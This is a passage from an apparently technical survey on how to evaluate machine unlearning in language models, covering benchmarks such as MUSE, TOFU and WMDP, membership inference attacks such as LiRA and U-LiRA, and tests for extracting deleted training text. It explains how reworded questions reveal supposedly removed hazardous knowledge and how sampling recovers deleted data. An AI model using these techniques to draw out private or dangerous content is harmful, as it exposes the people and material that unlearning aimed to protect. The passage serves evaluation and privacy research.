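5. Scalability: the results should hold up as the forget set grows.
6. Sustainability: they should also hold up when deletion requests arrive one after another.

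MUSE includes a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that only the privacy score uses it for comparison. On the two memorization scores, lower counts as better. This is especially a problem for the novels, because a model trained on the fan encyclopedia but not the novels could still answer many questions about the plot. An unlearned model that scored zero on those questions would therefore differ from the retrained model.

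The first tests covered eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced both kinds of memorization, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the most effective at removing text and facts, but it sharply reduced utility. *GROM* (2026) reports the same trade-off on the news articles, where several methods bring the forget-set memorization scores to zero by severely damaging the rest of the model. After gradient ascent and GradDiff, models scored 0.00 and 0.13 out of 100 on questions about the articles they were supposed to retain. GROM itself had the best combined score, 55.9, ahead of SimNPO with 49.8.

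Jin and colleagues test unlearning on knowledge the model already has, so nobody needs to add it first. From a list of famous people, they chose the 200 with the most Wikipedia views. They give the tester only each person's name and a short description, with no training documents. Because unlearning methods need text, Jin and colleagues suggest having the original model write about each person and using the result as a substitute forget set.

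The test has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, such as role-play requests. Another 11,379 questions test whether the model retains knowledge of "neighbours", subjects that the person's Wikipedia page links to. GPT-4 drafted the questions about each person, and Jin and colleagues kept those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could answer. In their experiments, unlearned models that failed ordinary questions often revealed the information in response to fill-in-the-blank sentences or adversarial prompts. Unlearning also damaged the models' knowledge of neighbours, and doing it for many people at once could make a model collapse.

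These results show a lot about how robust suppression is but little about removal, because nobody knows what a model trained without the person's documents would answer. Such a model would guess some facts from context and would probably know less about the neighbours. For example, removing every document about a novelist would also remove much of the training text about films of the novels. The benchmark would then penalise even a correctly retrained model for weak neighbour scores. Thaker and colleagues note that none of the original methods did well on both a person and the person's neighbours, and they suspect that the two goals may be incompatible.

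### WMDP

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, so that the public test wouldn't give instructions for causing harm. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. *TULIP* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry in the current version. The unlearning data is separate from the questions and consists of research papers from PubMed for biology and passages from GitHub for computer security. Unlearning succeeds if the model has low accuracy on the WMDP questions and high accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

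The original paper introduced RMU along with the benchmark. Thaker and colleagues reprint its results for Zephyr-7B, an open model:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

The overall MMLU score does not show the heavy losses in the two subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracies are slightly lower still in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), at 27% for RMU and 28% for NPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

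### Small changes that overturn results

A tester who asks about the forget set and the retain set separately can't distinguish a model that has lost some knowledge from one that has learned to recognise a topic. Thaker and colleagues looked for harmless changes to the questions that would distinguish the two models, using only queries that an ordinary user might type, without jailbreaks or strange strings of characters.

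For TOFU, they joined two questions in one prompt. One asked for the author born in Astana on a certain date, whom the model should have forgotten, and the other for an author born in Accra, whom it should remember. The retrained model got the Astana author wrong and the Accra author right, as it should. A model unlearned by preference optimization refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then scrambles the model's input, left the prompt unscrambled and named both authors correctly. Across the full set of pairs, both methods did much worse on the retained author than when that question came alone. Gradient ascent hardly changed, though its overall score was lower to begin with.

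For WMDP, the test used ordinary MMLU questions with one wrong option replaced by "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data. The correct option stayed where it was, and questions where the new option might have been right were dropped. RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than random guessing in every category tested.

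Unlearning created this weakness on WMDP, and language models' general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain it. In Thaker and colleagues' control, the model without unlearning generally did better after the swap, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. RMU had apparently trained the model to malfunction when certain words appeared.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reported excellent WMDP results for ECO. Thaker and colleagues traced the results in the paper's first version to the testing software, which put a line naming the subject before each question. Many subjects in the retain set had "college" in their names and the hazardous ones didn't, so ECO's classifier could sort the questions by that word. Without the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

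Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a benchmark called BLUR, with joined questions and swapped options for four suites. Existing methods again did much worse than on the original tests, and plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. One of their example questions, whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, is hard to classify cleanly as knowledge to forget or keep, because the answer is medically useful but the active substance is a potential biological weapon.

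These experiments are good evidence that particular models differ from a retrained one. But passing them shows only that a method handles two more kinds of question, and a developer can train for joined prompts as easily as for single ones.

### From chance accuracy to missing knowledge

The usual reading of a WMDP score rests on an inference that researchers sometimes spell out. *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* assumes that a model unlearned on a subject should guess at random, so accuracy near 25% indicates success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy on the benchmark as reflecting whether the model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". The argument needs three premises:

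1. The questions test the knowledge that the model was supposed to lose.
2. A model without that knowledge would score 25%.
3. A model that still had it would score higher.

Even if all three hold, the published scores don't quite fit the conclusion. On 1,273 questions, guessing would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. RMU's original 31.2% in biology is well outside that range, though "near chance" is a convention with no agreed limit. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, 31.2% means it knows about 8% of the answers, down from 52% before unlearning.

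A more serious difficulty is that a model can have the knowledge and still score 25%, because unlearning could disrupt only its choice between the letters A to D. Fan and colleagues tested this for twelve methods by asking the WMDP biology questions without options and having another model judge whether each reply implied the right answer. The original model's replies did so for 70% of the questions, the RMU model's for 16% and the NPO model's for 2%, although RMU and NPO had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy. Two other automatic judges ranked the main groups of methods in the same order.

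These results don't show that NPO forgets more thoroughly than RMU. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the NPO model's whole reply is "@nate@nate@nate@nate@nate", and NPO models also did much worse than RMU models at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four multiple-choice options down to similarly low levels, while RMU had kept a pattern closer to the original but changed the order. Neither free-form result has a baseline, so even RMU's 16% doesn't show by itself that knowledge remains, because some of it could be educated guessing.

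Reisizadeh and colleagues exposed the same behaviour by adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions.

| Model | Chose A, B, C or D | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| NPO | 5.9% | 94.2% |

When the NPO model had to choose among four answers, it scored 26%, about what guessing would produce. When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option, it almost never picked any of the other four. Reisizadeh and colleagues read this as over-unlearning, and the gibberish in the model's free-form replies supports their reading. The experiment alone doesn't prove it, because an honest model that was never trained on the subject might choose "I don't know" just as often. Adding the same option to questions about geography or law would help distinguish the two, because a damaged model would choose it there too.

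The format can affect the result in smaller ways. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that a tester can determine the model's choice from the probability of either the answer's letter or its text. After the same additional fine-tuning, accuracy returned to its old level under the letter method but didn't recover in the same way under the text method. Results can also differ between question formats. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that seemed to have unlearned Harry Potter when tested on sentence completion but still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

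The assumption that an ignorant model would score 25% is no safer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 of the computer-security questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which an attack had raised the unlearned model's accuracy, and in one of the other seven. Someone who always chose the longest option would have got 12 of the 28 right (43%) without knowing anything about computers. The sample is far too small to estimate a baseline for all 1,987 questions, but it does cast doubt on the 25% figure.

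The questions also don't match the unlearning data well. *SHRED* (2026) searched the supplied documents for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for only 46% of the computer security answers and 93% of the biology answers, though many of the biology matches were coincidences. A model retrained without these documents would therefore probably still answer many of the questions, from other sources or by reasoning. If the retrained model would score 40%, an unlearned model that scores 25% has overshot by 15 points, but the benchmark counts this as success.

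The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a model trained without any material on cyberattacks could still infer enough about them to score 80% on a hacking test. Anyone who expected an unlearned model to score near chance would then judge one that scored 80% a failure.

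## Membership inference: does the model still treat the deleted text as seen?

A model can answer questions about a text badly and still assign the text unusually high probability. Membership inference tests for this. The tester uses the probabilities the model assigns to a text, rather than its answers to questions, to guess whether the text was in the training data.

Membership can be sensitive on its own. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing a disease, where anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never outputs any of the record. Membership inference can also help test whether unlearning removed the forget set's influence, because a model that never saw the forget set should treat it like other unseen text.

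### The game

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines the test as a game. A developer trains a model and unlearns the forget set, then tosses a coin to pick either a text from the forget set or a text from the same source that the model never saw. An attacker receives the text and the unlearned model and guesses which kind of text it is, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing at random. The attacker may know how the developer trained and unlearned the model and what kind of data went into it.

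If unlearning is exact, no attacker can do better than chance. But an attacker who does no better than chance may just be weak, so a failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning was exact. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that an auditor, unlike a real attacker, hopes the attack on deleted data will fail. A developer that audits its own model therefore has little incentive to look for a better attack.

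### From probabilities to a score

The cheapest attacks reduce a text to one number. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th of the text's $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. Four scores are common:

- LOSS is the average loss, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ln p_t$. A low value suggests that the text was in the training data.
- ZLib divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with the program zlib. This corrects for repetitive text, which any model predicts well.
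- Min-K% Prob averages $\ln p_t$ over only the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Even an unfamiliar text contains many easy words, so training shows most clearly in the hard ones, such as a surname.
- Min-K%++ first replaces each $\ln p_t$ by $(\ln p_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all tokens that the model might have produced there. A probability of 0.1 is high where a thousand words could follow and low where one word is nearly certain.

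Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 to the tokens of a five-token text it never saw. The text's LOSS is 1.26, and its Min-K% score with $k = 40$, which uses the last two tokens, is −2.65. If training raises the last three probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the LOSS falls to 0.59 and the Min-K% score rises to −1.06.

Some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard, whether or not the model trained on them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for LOSS, but it affects all four scores. ZLib and Min-K%++ correct for it only roughly.

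To judge a whole forget set, the tester computes an AUC. Suppose there are four forget-set texts and four unseen texts, and the unseen texts have LOSS values of 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. Pairing each forget-set text with each unseen text gives 16 pairs, and the AUC is the share of these pairs in which the forget-set text has the lower loss.

| Model | Losses on the forget set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 | 0.81 |
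| Well unlearned | 2.0, 2.1, 2.7, 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Over-unlearned | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.00 |
| Unevenly unlearned | 0.5, 0.6, 8, 9 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0 is no better than an AUC of 1, because an attacker who notices that the deleted texts have very high losses can reverse the rule and pick them out every time. The last model has a misleadingly good AUC because two texts that it still predicts too well cancel out two whose losses unlearning has raised too much. All four losses fall outside the range for unseen texts, so an attacker who checks for both unusually low and unusually high losses would identify all four texts.

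### PrivLeak and the retrained model

The privacy score in the MUSE benchmark compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues use Min-K% Prob to separate the forget set from held-out text, and define

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}.$$

Their AUC runs in the opposite direction from the one in the table above. It is close to 0 for the original model and close to 1 for a heavily over-unlearned one, so a negative PrivLeak means too little unlearning and a positive one too much. They count anything between −5% and 5% as success. Results on the BBC articles included these:

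| Model | PrivLeak | Score on questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 55.0 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 108.1% | 27.3 |

The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so GradDiff's 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. An attacker could pick out the deleted articles almost perfectly because the model assigned them such low probability. Gradient ascent came closest to the target, but its model could no longer answer anything. It probably scored well because a ruined model assigns low probability to all text, so an attacker can't use those probabilities to tell deleted articles from unseen ones. A PrivLeak near zero is therefore evidence of removal only if the model still works.

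This formula uses one number from the retrained model, which is 0.47 for the BBC articles. Using 0.5 instead would have worked almost as well, because Lee and colleagues randomly assigned the articles to be forgotten, kept or held out. GradDiff would then have scored 96%. Researchers still use the version with the retrained model, for instance in *EvoMU* (2026).

### Aiming for 0.5

If nobody can retrain the model, an auditor can assume that a membership inference attack on a retrained model would have an AUC of 0.5. The auditor then tests how well the attack separates the forget set from unseen text on the unlearned model, and counts an AUC near 0.5 as success.

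Some papers do not use even this target. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), which deals with image classifiers, notes that 0.5 is random guessing but marks lower values as better without setting a lower limit. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats higher values as better. Its best method scored 0.637 on 1% of TOFU's authors, compared with 0.613 for RMU. If a retrained model would score 0.65, the best method is indeed the closest, but if it would score 0.5, both methods went too far and RMU is closer. Scoring TOFU's retrained model would show which is the case. The paper calls membership inference only a complementary check because results depend on how the comparison texts are chosen.

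The choice of unseen texts is the weakest point of the 0.5 target, because they must match the forget set in everything that affects the score except presence in the training data. For a forget set of patient records, unused records from the same hospital are a good match. It is much harder to find an unseen equivalent of the Harry Potter novels or of the research literature on a toxin.

Differences in date have misled researchers. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of studies that treated text from before a model's training cutoff as seen and later text as unseen. These studies reported AUCs of around 0.8. But newer text contains new names and events, so a score can separate the two groups without detecting membership. In tests with properly matched texts, the same kinds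 of attack often barely beat guessing.

An auditor can make the same mistake by treating 0.5 as the target score. Suppose she compares deleted articles from 2023 with unseen articles from 2026, and the older article would be more predictable under a retrained model in 70% of pairs. The correct score for an unlearned model is then 0.7, and a model that scores 0.5 is over-unlearned. She would pass the over-unlearned model and fail the correct one.

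A retrained model can score above 0.5 even when the deleted and unseen texts are perfectly matched, because it may have trained on quotations or near-copies of the deleted texts that remain in the retain set. Planting random strings in the training data and holding back similar ones makes the match exact, but someone has to do this before training.

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, state the matching assumption as part of their measure. They compare the loss $L(x)$ of a deleted text with the losses of $n$ reference texts $r_i$ that were never in the training data:

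$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x)}{L(x) + L(r_i)}.$$

A value below one half means that $x$ is more predictable to the model than the references are. If $x$ has a loss of 2 and two references have losses of 6 and 3, then $g(x)$ is 0.325. Ideally, the auditor would compare $g(x)$ with its value in the retrained model. Relative exposure instead uses the original model's average $g$ for unseen texts that resemble $x$, and subtracts $\log_2 g(x)$ from the logarithm of that average. If the average is 0.45, the relative exposure is $\log_2(0.45/0.325)$, or about 0.47. The positive sign means that $x$ is still more predictable to the unlearned model than an unseen text should be.

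Baluta and colleagues report that this approximation worked as well as the version with a retrained model, in a translation model of 220 million parameters. They expect it to be better when the forget set is small, because a small set has little effect on how the original model treats similar texts. It therefore suits the deletion of a single record. If the forget set contains most of the training text on a subject, the original model learned the subject from that set, and unseen texts on the subject will score as more familiar under it than under a retrained model. The auditor would then use too lenient a threshold and accept a model that retains some of the deleted knowledge.

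### Can the attack detect anything?

In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, a loss-based attack gave AUCs close to 0.5 for every unlearned model and for the original model, which had trained on the forget set. *UNO* interprets these results as minimal leakage, but they could equally mean that the attack can't detect training data. In that case, an AUC of 0.5 after unlearning gives no information about whether the unlearning worked.

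Membership inference has been difficult on language models from the start. As Hayes and colleagues (2025) recount, Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that common attacks often did no better than chance. Either the attacks were poor, or pretraining leaves little trace of any single text.

To decide between them, Hayes and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), at a scale nobody had tried. The attacker trains many reference models and, for each text, checks whether the audited model more closely resembles those trained with the text or those trained without it. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them as references in each attack.

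The attack clearly beat guessing, so the weakness of earlier attacks was part of the explanation. But when Hayes and colleagues trained each model on the amount of data a standard rule prescribes for its size, in a single pass as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model of 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Departing from the rule could raise it. A model of 140 million parameters, trained once on about 1 million examples instead of the prescribed 7 million, gave an AUC of 0.753. Repetition also raised the AUC, from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model saw half the data twice instead of all of it once, and from 0.57 to 0.80 when another model was trained for ten passes over the data.

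Attack scores this close to chance limit what an auditor can conclude about pretraining data. Suppose her attack gives an AUC of 0.55 on the original model and 0.50 after unlearning. With 100 texts in each group, an attack with a true AUC of 0.5 will usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58, so the drop could be chance. With 1,000 texts in each group, the range narrows to about 0.475 to 0.525, and the drop becomes evidence that something changed. She should always report the original model's score, because if the attack couldn't detect the text before unlearning, a score near 0.5 afterward doesn't show that unlearning worked.

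The test works better on fine-tuning data, because developers often train on a small collection many times. On the BBC articles, Min-K% Prob separated seen from unseen text almost perfectly in the original model. Retraining a reference model also takes the least compute in this setting, so auditors have the least need for membership inference here.

It is unclear how far this applies to today's largest models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data was fixed, but the pattern disappeared when they increased the data in proportion to model size.

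Membership inference is less reliable for one person's record than the average results suggest. For many texts, the attack's prediction was close to random, and changing only the order of the training batches could reverse it. Detecting that a text was in the training data also does not mean that an attacker can easily extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. But an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens of the most easily extracted of them would have needed about 230,000 attempts to get the next 50 with 90% probability.

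### A stronger attack on unlearned models

Hayes and colleagues (2024) adapted LiRA to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. For each text, the attacker prepares two groups of models. Models in the first group train on the text and then unlearn it, and models in the second group never see it. The attacker fits a normal distribution to the text's scores in each group, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. If the text's score in the audited model is $s$, the probability that the model trained on the text and unlearned it is

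$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $s$.

Suppose a text has an average loss of 3.0 in models that unlearned it and 2.4 in models that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If its loss in the audited model is 2.9, the formula gives 95%. An attack with one threshold for all texts would miss this, because losses on unseen texts range from 1.9 to 3.0. Hayes and colleagues call this a population attack, and most papers on unlearning used one.

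In tests on image classifiers, a population attack was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods, which looks like near-perfect forgetting. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the methods in much the same order, so a weak attack may still show which of two methods is better while overstating how well both forget.

The averages also hid harm to some people. Under every method, some deleted examples became easier to identify than before unlearning. So did many examples in the retain set, whose owners had not requested deletion. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest, made nearly 70% of the retained examples easier to identify.

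Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 sample conversations and 300 texts of their own: 100 random strings, 100 exchanges that revealed private facts such as a salary, and 100 false answers to harmless questions. After 15 passes, the model could reproduce all 300. They then unlearned each group separately, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retain set alone. A population attack again suggested that unlearning had succeeded, but U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or more throughout, except on the random strings.

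Even the exception lasted only briefly when Hayes and colleagues continued training on the retain set. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes and became easier to identify from the third. By the tenth, the attack did as well as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to over-unlearning, which gives a text such a large loss that the loss itself identifies it.

They also tried to design an unlearning method that would defeat the attack. During gradient ascent on the random strings, they excluded each string once its probability fell to the average for models not trained on it. The probabilities of many excluded strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

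An accuracy of 80% is strong evidence against removal, because the attacker would have scored only 50% on a retrained model. Like a large FADE value, though, it doesn't show that the model still holds the salaries. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the collection was small and the model had memorised all of it. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because U-LiRA assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Hayes and colleagues show that an unlearning method can give the scores a different shape, such as one with two peaks, that the attack handles badly.

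The greater problem is cost. U-LiRA needs a group of models that never saw the text, which means retraining many models when the evaluator lacks even one. Hayes and colleagues could do this for PaLM 2 because their collection of extra texts was tiny. They fine-tuned 20 models with the texts and 20 without, and used ten of each as references. For pretraining data, 20 reference models would cost $55 million before any unlearning, at the $2.75 million per model estimated earlier for a 32-billion-weight Olmo model. Using fewer references weakens the attack. In the 2025 experiments, going from one reference model to eight raised LiRA's AUC by 13%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by almost 8% more.

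An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can also gain accuracy by comparing them. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the differences between the two models exposed deleted data more than the original model alone did.

### Auditing without reference models

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that the usual membership inference attack is poorly suited to auditing unlearning. The attack is trained to distinguish training data from unseen data, but auditors apply it to deleted data, which may resemble neither. A failed attack can therefore wrongly suggest that the model has forgotten the data. Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference, estimates how far the deleted data as a group has moved from resembling training data to resembling unseen data, without training extra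 models or classifying individual examples.

The auditor takes the model's internal features (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) for known training data, unseen data and deleted data. SMI treats the third distribution as a mixture of the other two and estimates the unseen share $\rho$. For the averages, the mixture implies

$$\mu_{\text{deleted}} = \rho\,\mu_{\text{unseen}} + (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{training}}.$$

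If a feature averages 2 on training data, 6 on unseen data and 5 on deleted data, then $\rho = 0.75$. The actual method compares the spread of many features at once. A more accurate variant, SMI-M, uses a kernel to compare whole distributions. In one timing test, SMI-M took about four seconds, while training a single reference model took 41 minutes.

This method needs no reference models, but its scores are hard to interpret without a retrained model. If the estimate were exact, a retrained model would score 100%. SMI-M gave 89.8% for an image classifier retrained without 5% of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Across all the settings in that comparison, retrained models scored between 89.8% and 94.0%. The unlearning method SCRUB scored 76.3% in the 5% setting. Without the retrained model's score, a reader might conclude that SCRUB left 24 points of membership signal, when the gap to retraining was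 under 14.

SMI still requires unseen data that matches the deleted data, and it also requires access to the model's internals. Sun and colleagues advise having at least 20 examples per class, so SMI can't settle a dispute about one record. The mixture assumption can also fail. If over-unlearning pushes the deleted average in the example above to 8, the equation gives $\rho = 1.5$, which is impossible for a share. Sun and colleagues saw impossible values when adversarial examples were used to fake unlearning, and they suggest treating them as a warning. All of their experiments used image classifiers, so the 90% figure may not carry over to language models.

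In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) address the problem of mismatched texts by borrowing a measure from cryptography called advantage, which is how much better an adversary does than chance. They define it as the difference between how often the attack labels deleted texts as seen and how often it labels test texts as seen, averaged over every possible way of dividing the data. Each text then appears equally often as a deleted text and as a test text, so any bias toward particular texts cancels out. They prove that every attack, however biased, has an advantage of exactly zero against a model retrained without the deleted texts.

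They also connect the measure to the formal definition of approximate unlearning. If a method meets that definition with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, no attack can have an advantage above

$$2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on the advantage is about 0.12. A measured advantage of 0.3 would refute a claim to meet that definition, unless sampling error explained the excess. A low measured advantage can't confirm the claim, because a better attack might achieve a higher one.

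Since nobody can try every division of the data, Tu and colleagues use two. In their SWAP test, the tester trains a model on the retain set and the forget set, then unlearns the forget set. She then swaps the forget set with an equally large test set and repeats the process. Suppose the attack labels 60% of the first set and 40% of the second as seen because of their topics, even in a model that saw neither. For retraining, the forget set's rate minus the test set's rate is +20 points before the swap and −20 points after, which averages to zero. If an imperfect unlearning method leaves the attack labeling another 20 points of the forget set as seen, the differences are +40 and 0, and their average is the 20 points that unlearning failed to remove. Two randomly chosen divisions wouldn't work, because Tu and colleagues prove that an attack could then reach the maximum advantage even against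 retraining.

The SWAP test needs no retrained model and doesn't assume that the unseen texts match the deleted ones. But it requires a second model trained on the retain set plus the test set, which takes slightly more compute than retraining on the retain set alone, so a developer who can run the test could have retrained instead. Tu and colleagues suggest running it on a small scale to compare unlearning methods, and in their experiments with image classifiers the ranking of methods stayed consistent when they changed the size of the dataset. An auditor would still have to assume that a small-scale result for a method applies to the large model she is examining.

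The SWAP test gives more sensible results than an uncorrected AUC. All six approximate methods that Tu and colleagues tried looked worse than doing nothing when judged by the AUC. In the SWAP test, a method called SSD scored 0.888, well ahead of the others, while retraining scored 0.993. The scores still depend on the strength of the attacks. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks, so SSD's score may fall under a stronger attack.

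## Extraction and leak rates: can the deleted content be drawn out?

Membership inference can show that a model still responds to a deleted text as it would to training data, even when nobody could extract the text. An extraction test gives the model part of the forget set, or a question about it, and checks whether the missing content appears in the output. Such a leak is close to the harm that a patient or publisher usually has in mind. But the model can also produce a correct output by guessing, so this test needs a baseline too.

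### Completing a passage

The most common extraction test uses 100-token passages of training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (roughly 38 English words), called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, called the suffix. The extraction rate is the share of passages that the model completes exactly.

Two other measures give partial credit. Exact memorization is the share of a text's tokens that the model ranks as most probable when given the true text before them. Extraction strength measures how little of a text the model must be given to reproduce the rest without error. If it needs at least the first $m$ of $n$ tokens, the extraction strength is $1 - m/n$.

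Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model's top prediction is right for all of them except the fourth. Exact memorization is 0.9. Extraction strength is 0.6, because the model can write the last six tokens once it has the first four. A tester would fail to extract the rest of the answer by supplying the first two tokens but would succeed by supplying the first five.

### Greedy and sampled output

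These measures normally rely on greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a prompt gives the same output every time. Chat services usually draw the next token at random, with likelier tokens having a higher chance. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, describe the usual settings:

- Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.
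- Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share $p$ of the probability.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With top-p at 0.7, the program draws from the first two. With top-p at 0.2, it can only pick the first, which is the same as greedy decoding.

Greedy output understates what a model can reproduce, because it departs from the training text wherever the correct token is not the model's top choice. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which a 12-billion-parameter model ranks the correct token second at one position. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from *The Great Gatsby*.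 The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3% in a Llama model, but greedy decoding produced a slightly different one with a probability of 14.8%. The standard test counts this as a failure, although the model would write the exact passage about once in seven attempts when sampled.

Probabilistic extraction measures that chance directly. For a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, it multiplies the probabilities of the suffix tokens:

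$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The tester can compute this in one pass through the text, without sampling anything. The result shrinks quickly with length: if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the suffix as a whole has about 0.5%. To get the suffix at least once with probability $p$, an attacker needs

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

attempts, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) spells out. For the passage from *Gatsby*, 15 attempts give a 90% chance. For a passage with $p_z = 0.1\%$, the attacker needs about 2,300.

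Tiwari and Suh compared greedy decoding with sampling on Llama and OPT models. Sampling extracted more than greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per passage, depending on the data and the sampling method. For an attacker with 30 attempts, the usual extraction rate understated the leakage from sampling by a factor of up to 2.14.

Counting only exact matches also misses some extractable text. When Cooper and colleagues (2026) accepted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Allowing errors usually doesn't help with short targets. Tiwari and Suh found that 85% to 95% of four-token names were no easier to produce with one or two wrong tokens than exactly, because the model has to continue correctly after its own mistake.

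### The worst of k answers

Wording matters less when the target is a fact. A model can reveal a diagnosis in many sentences that never appeared in its training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore score the content of each answer, and they assume that an attacker can ask the same question many times. If $k$ sampled answers have scores $S_1, \dots, S_k$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full leak, then

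$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \leq j \leq k} S_j\right].$$

This is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. If each answer is scored only as leaking or not leaking, it is the probability that at least one of them leaks.

A tester who draws exactly $k$ answers gets a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number $n$ and average over every possible group of $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate is

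$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. Suppose 2 of 10 answers leak and $k = 5$. There are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain only safe answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. It is tempting to take the leak rate of 20% and compute $1 - 0.8^5$, which is about 0.67, but that method gives results that are too low on average.

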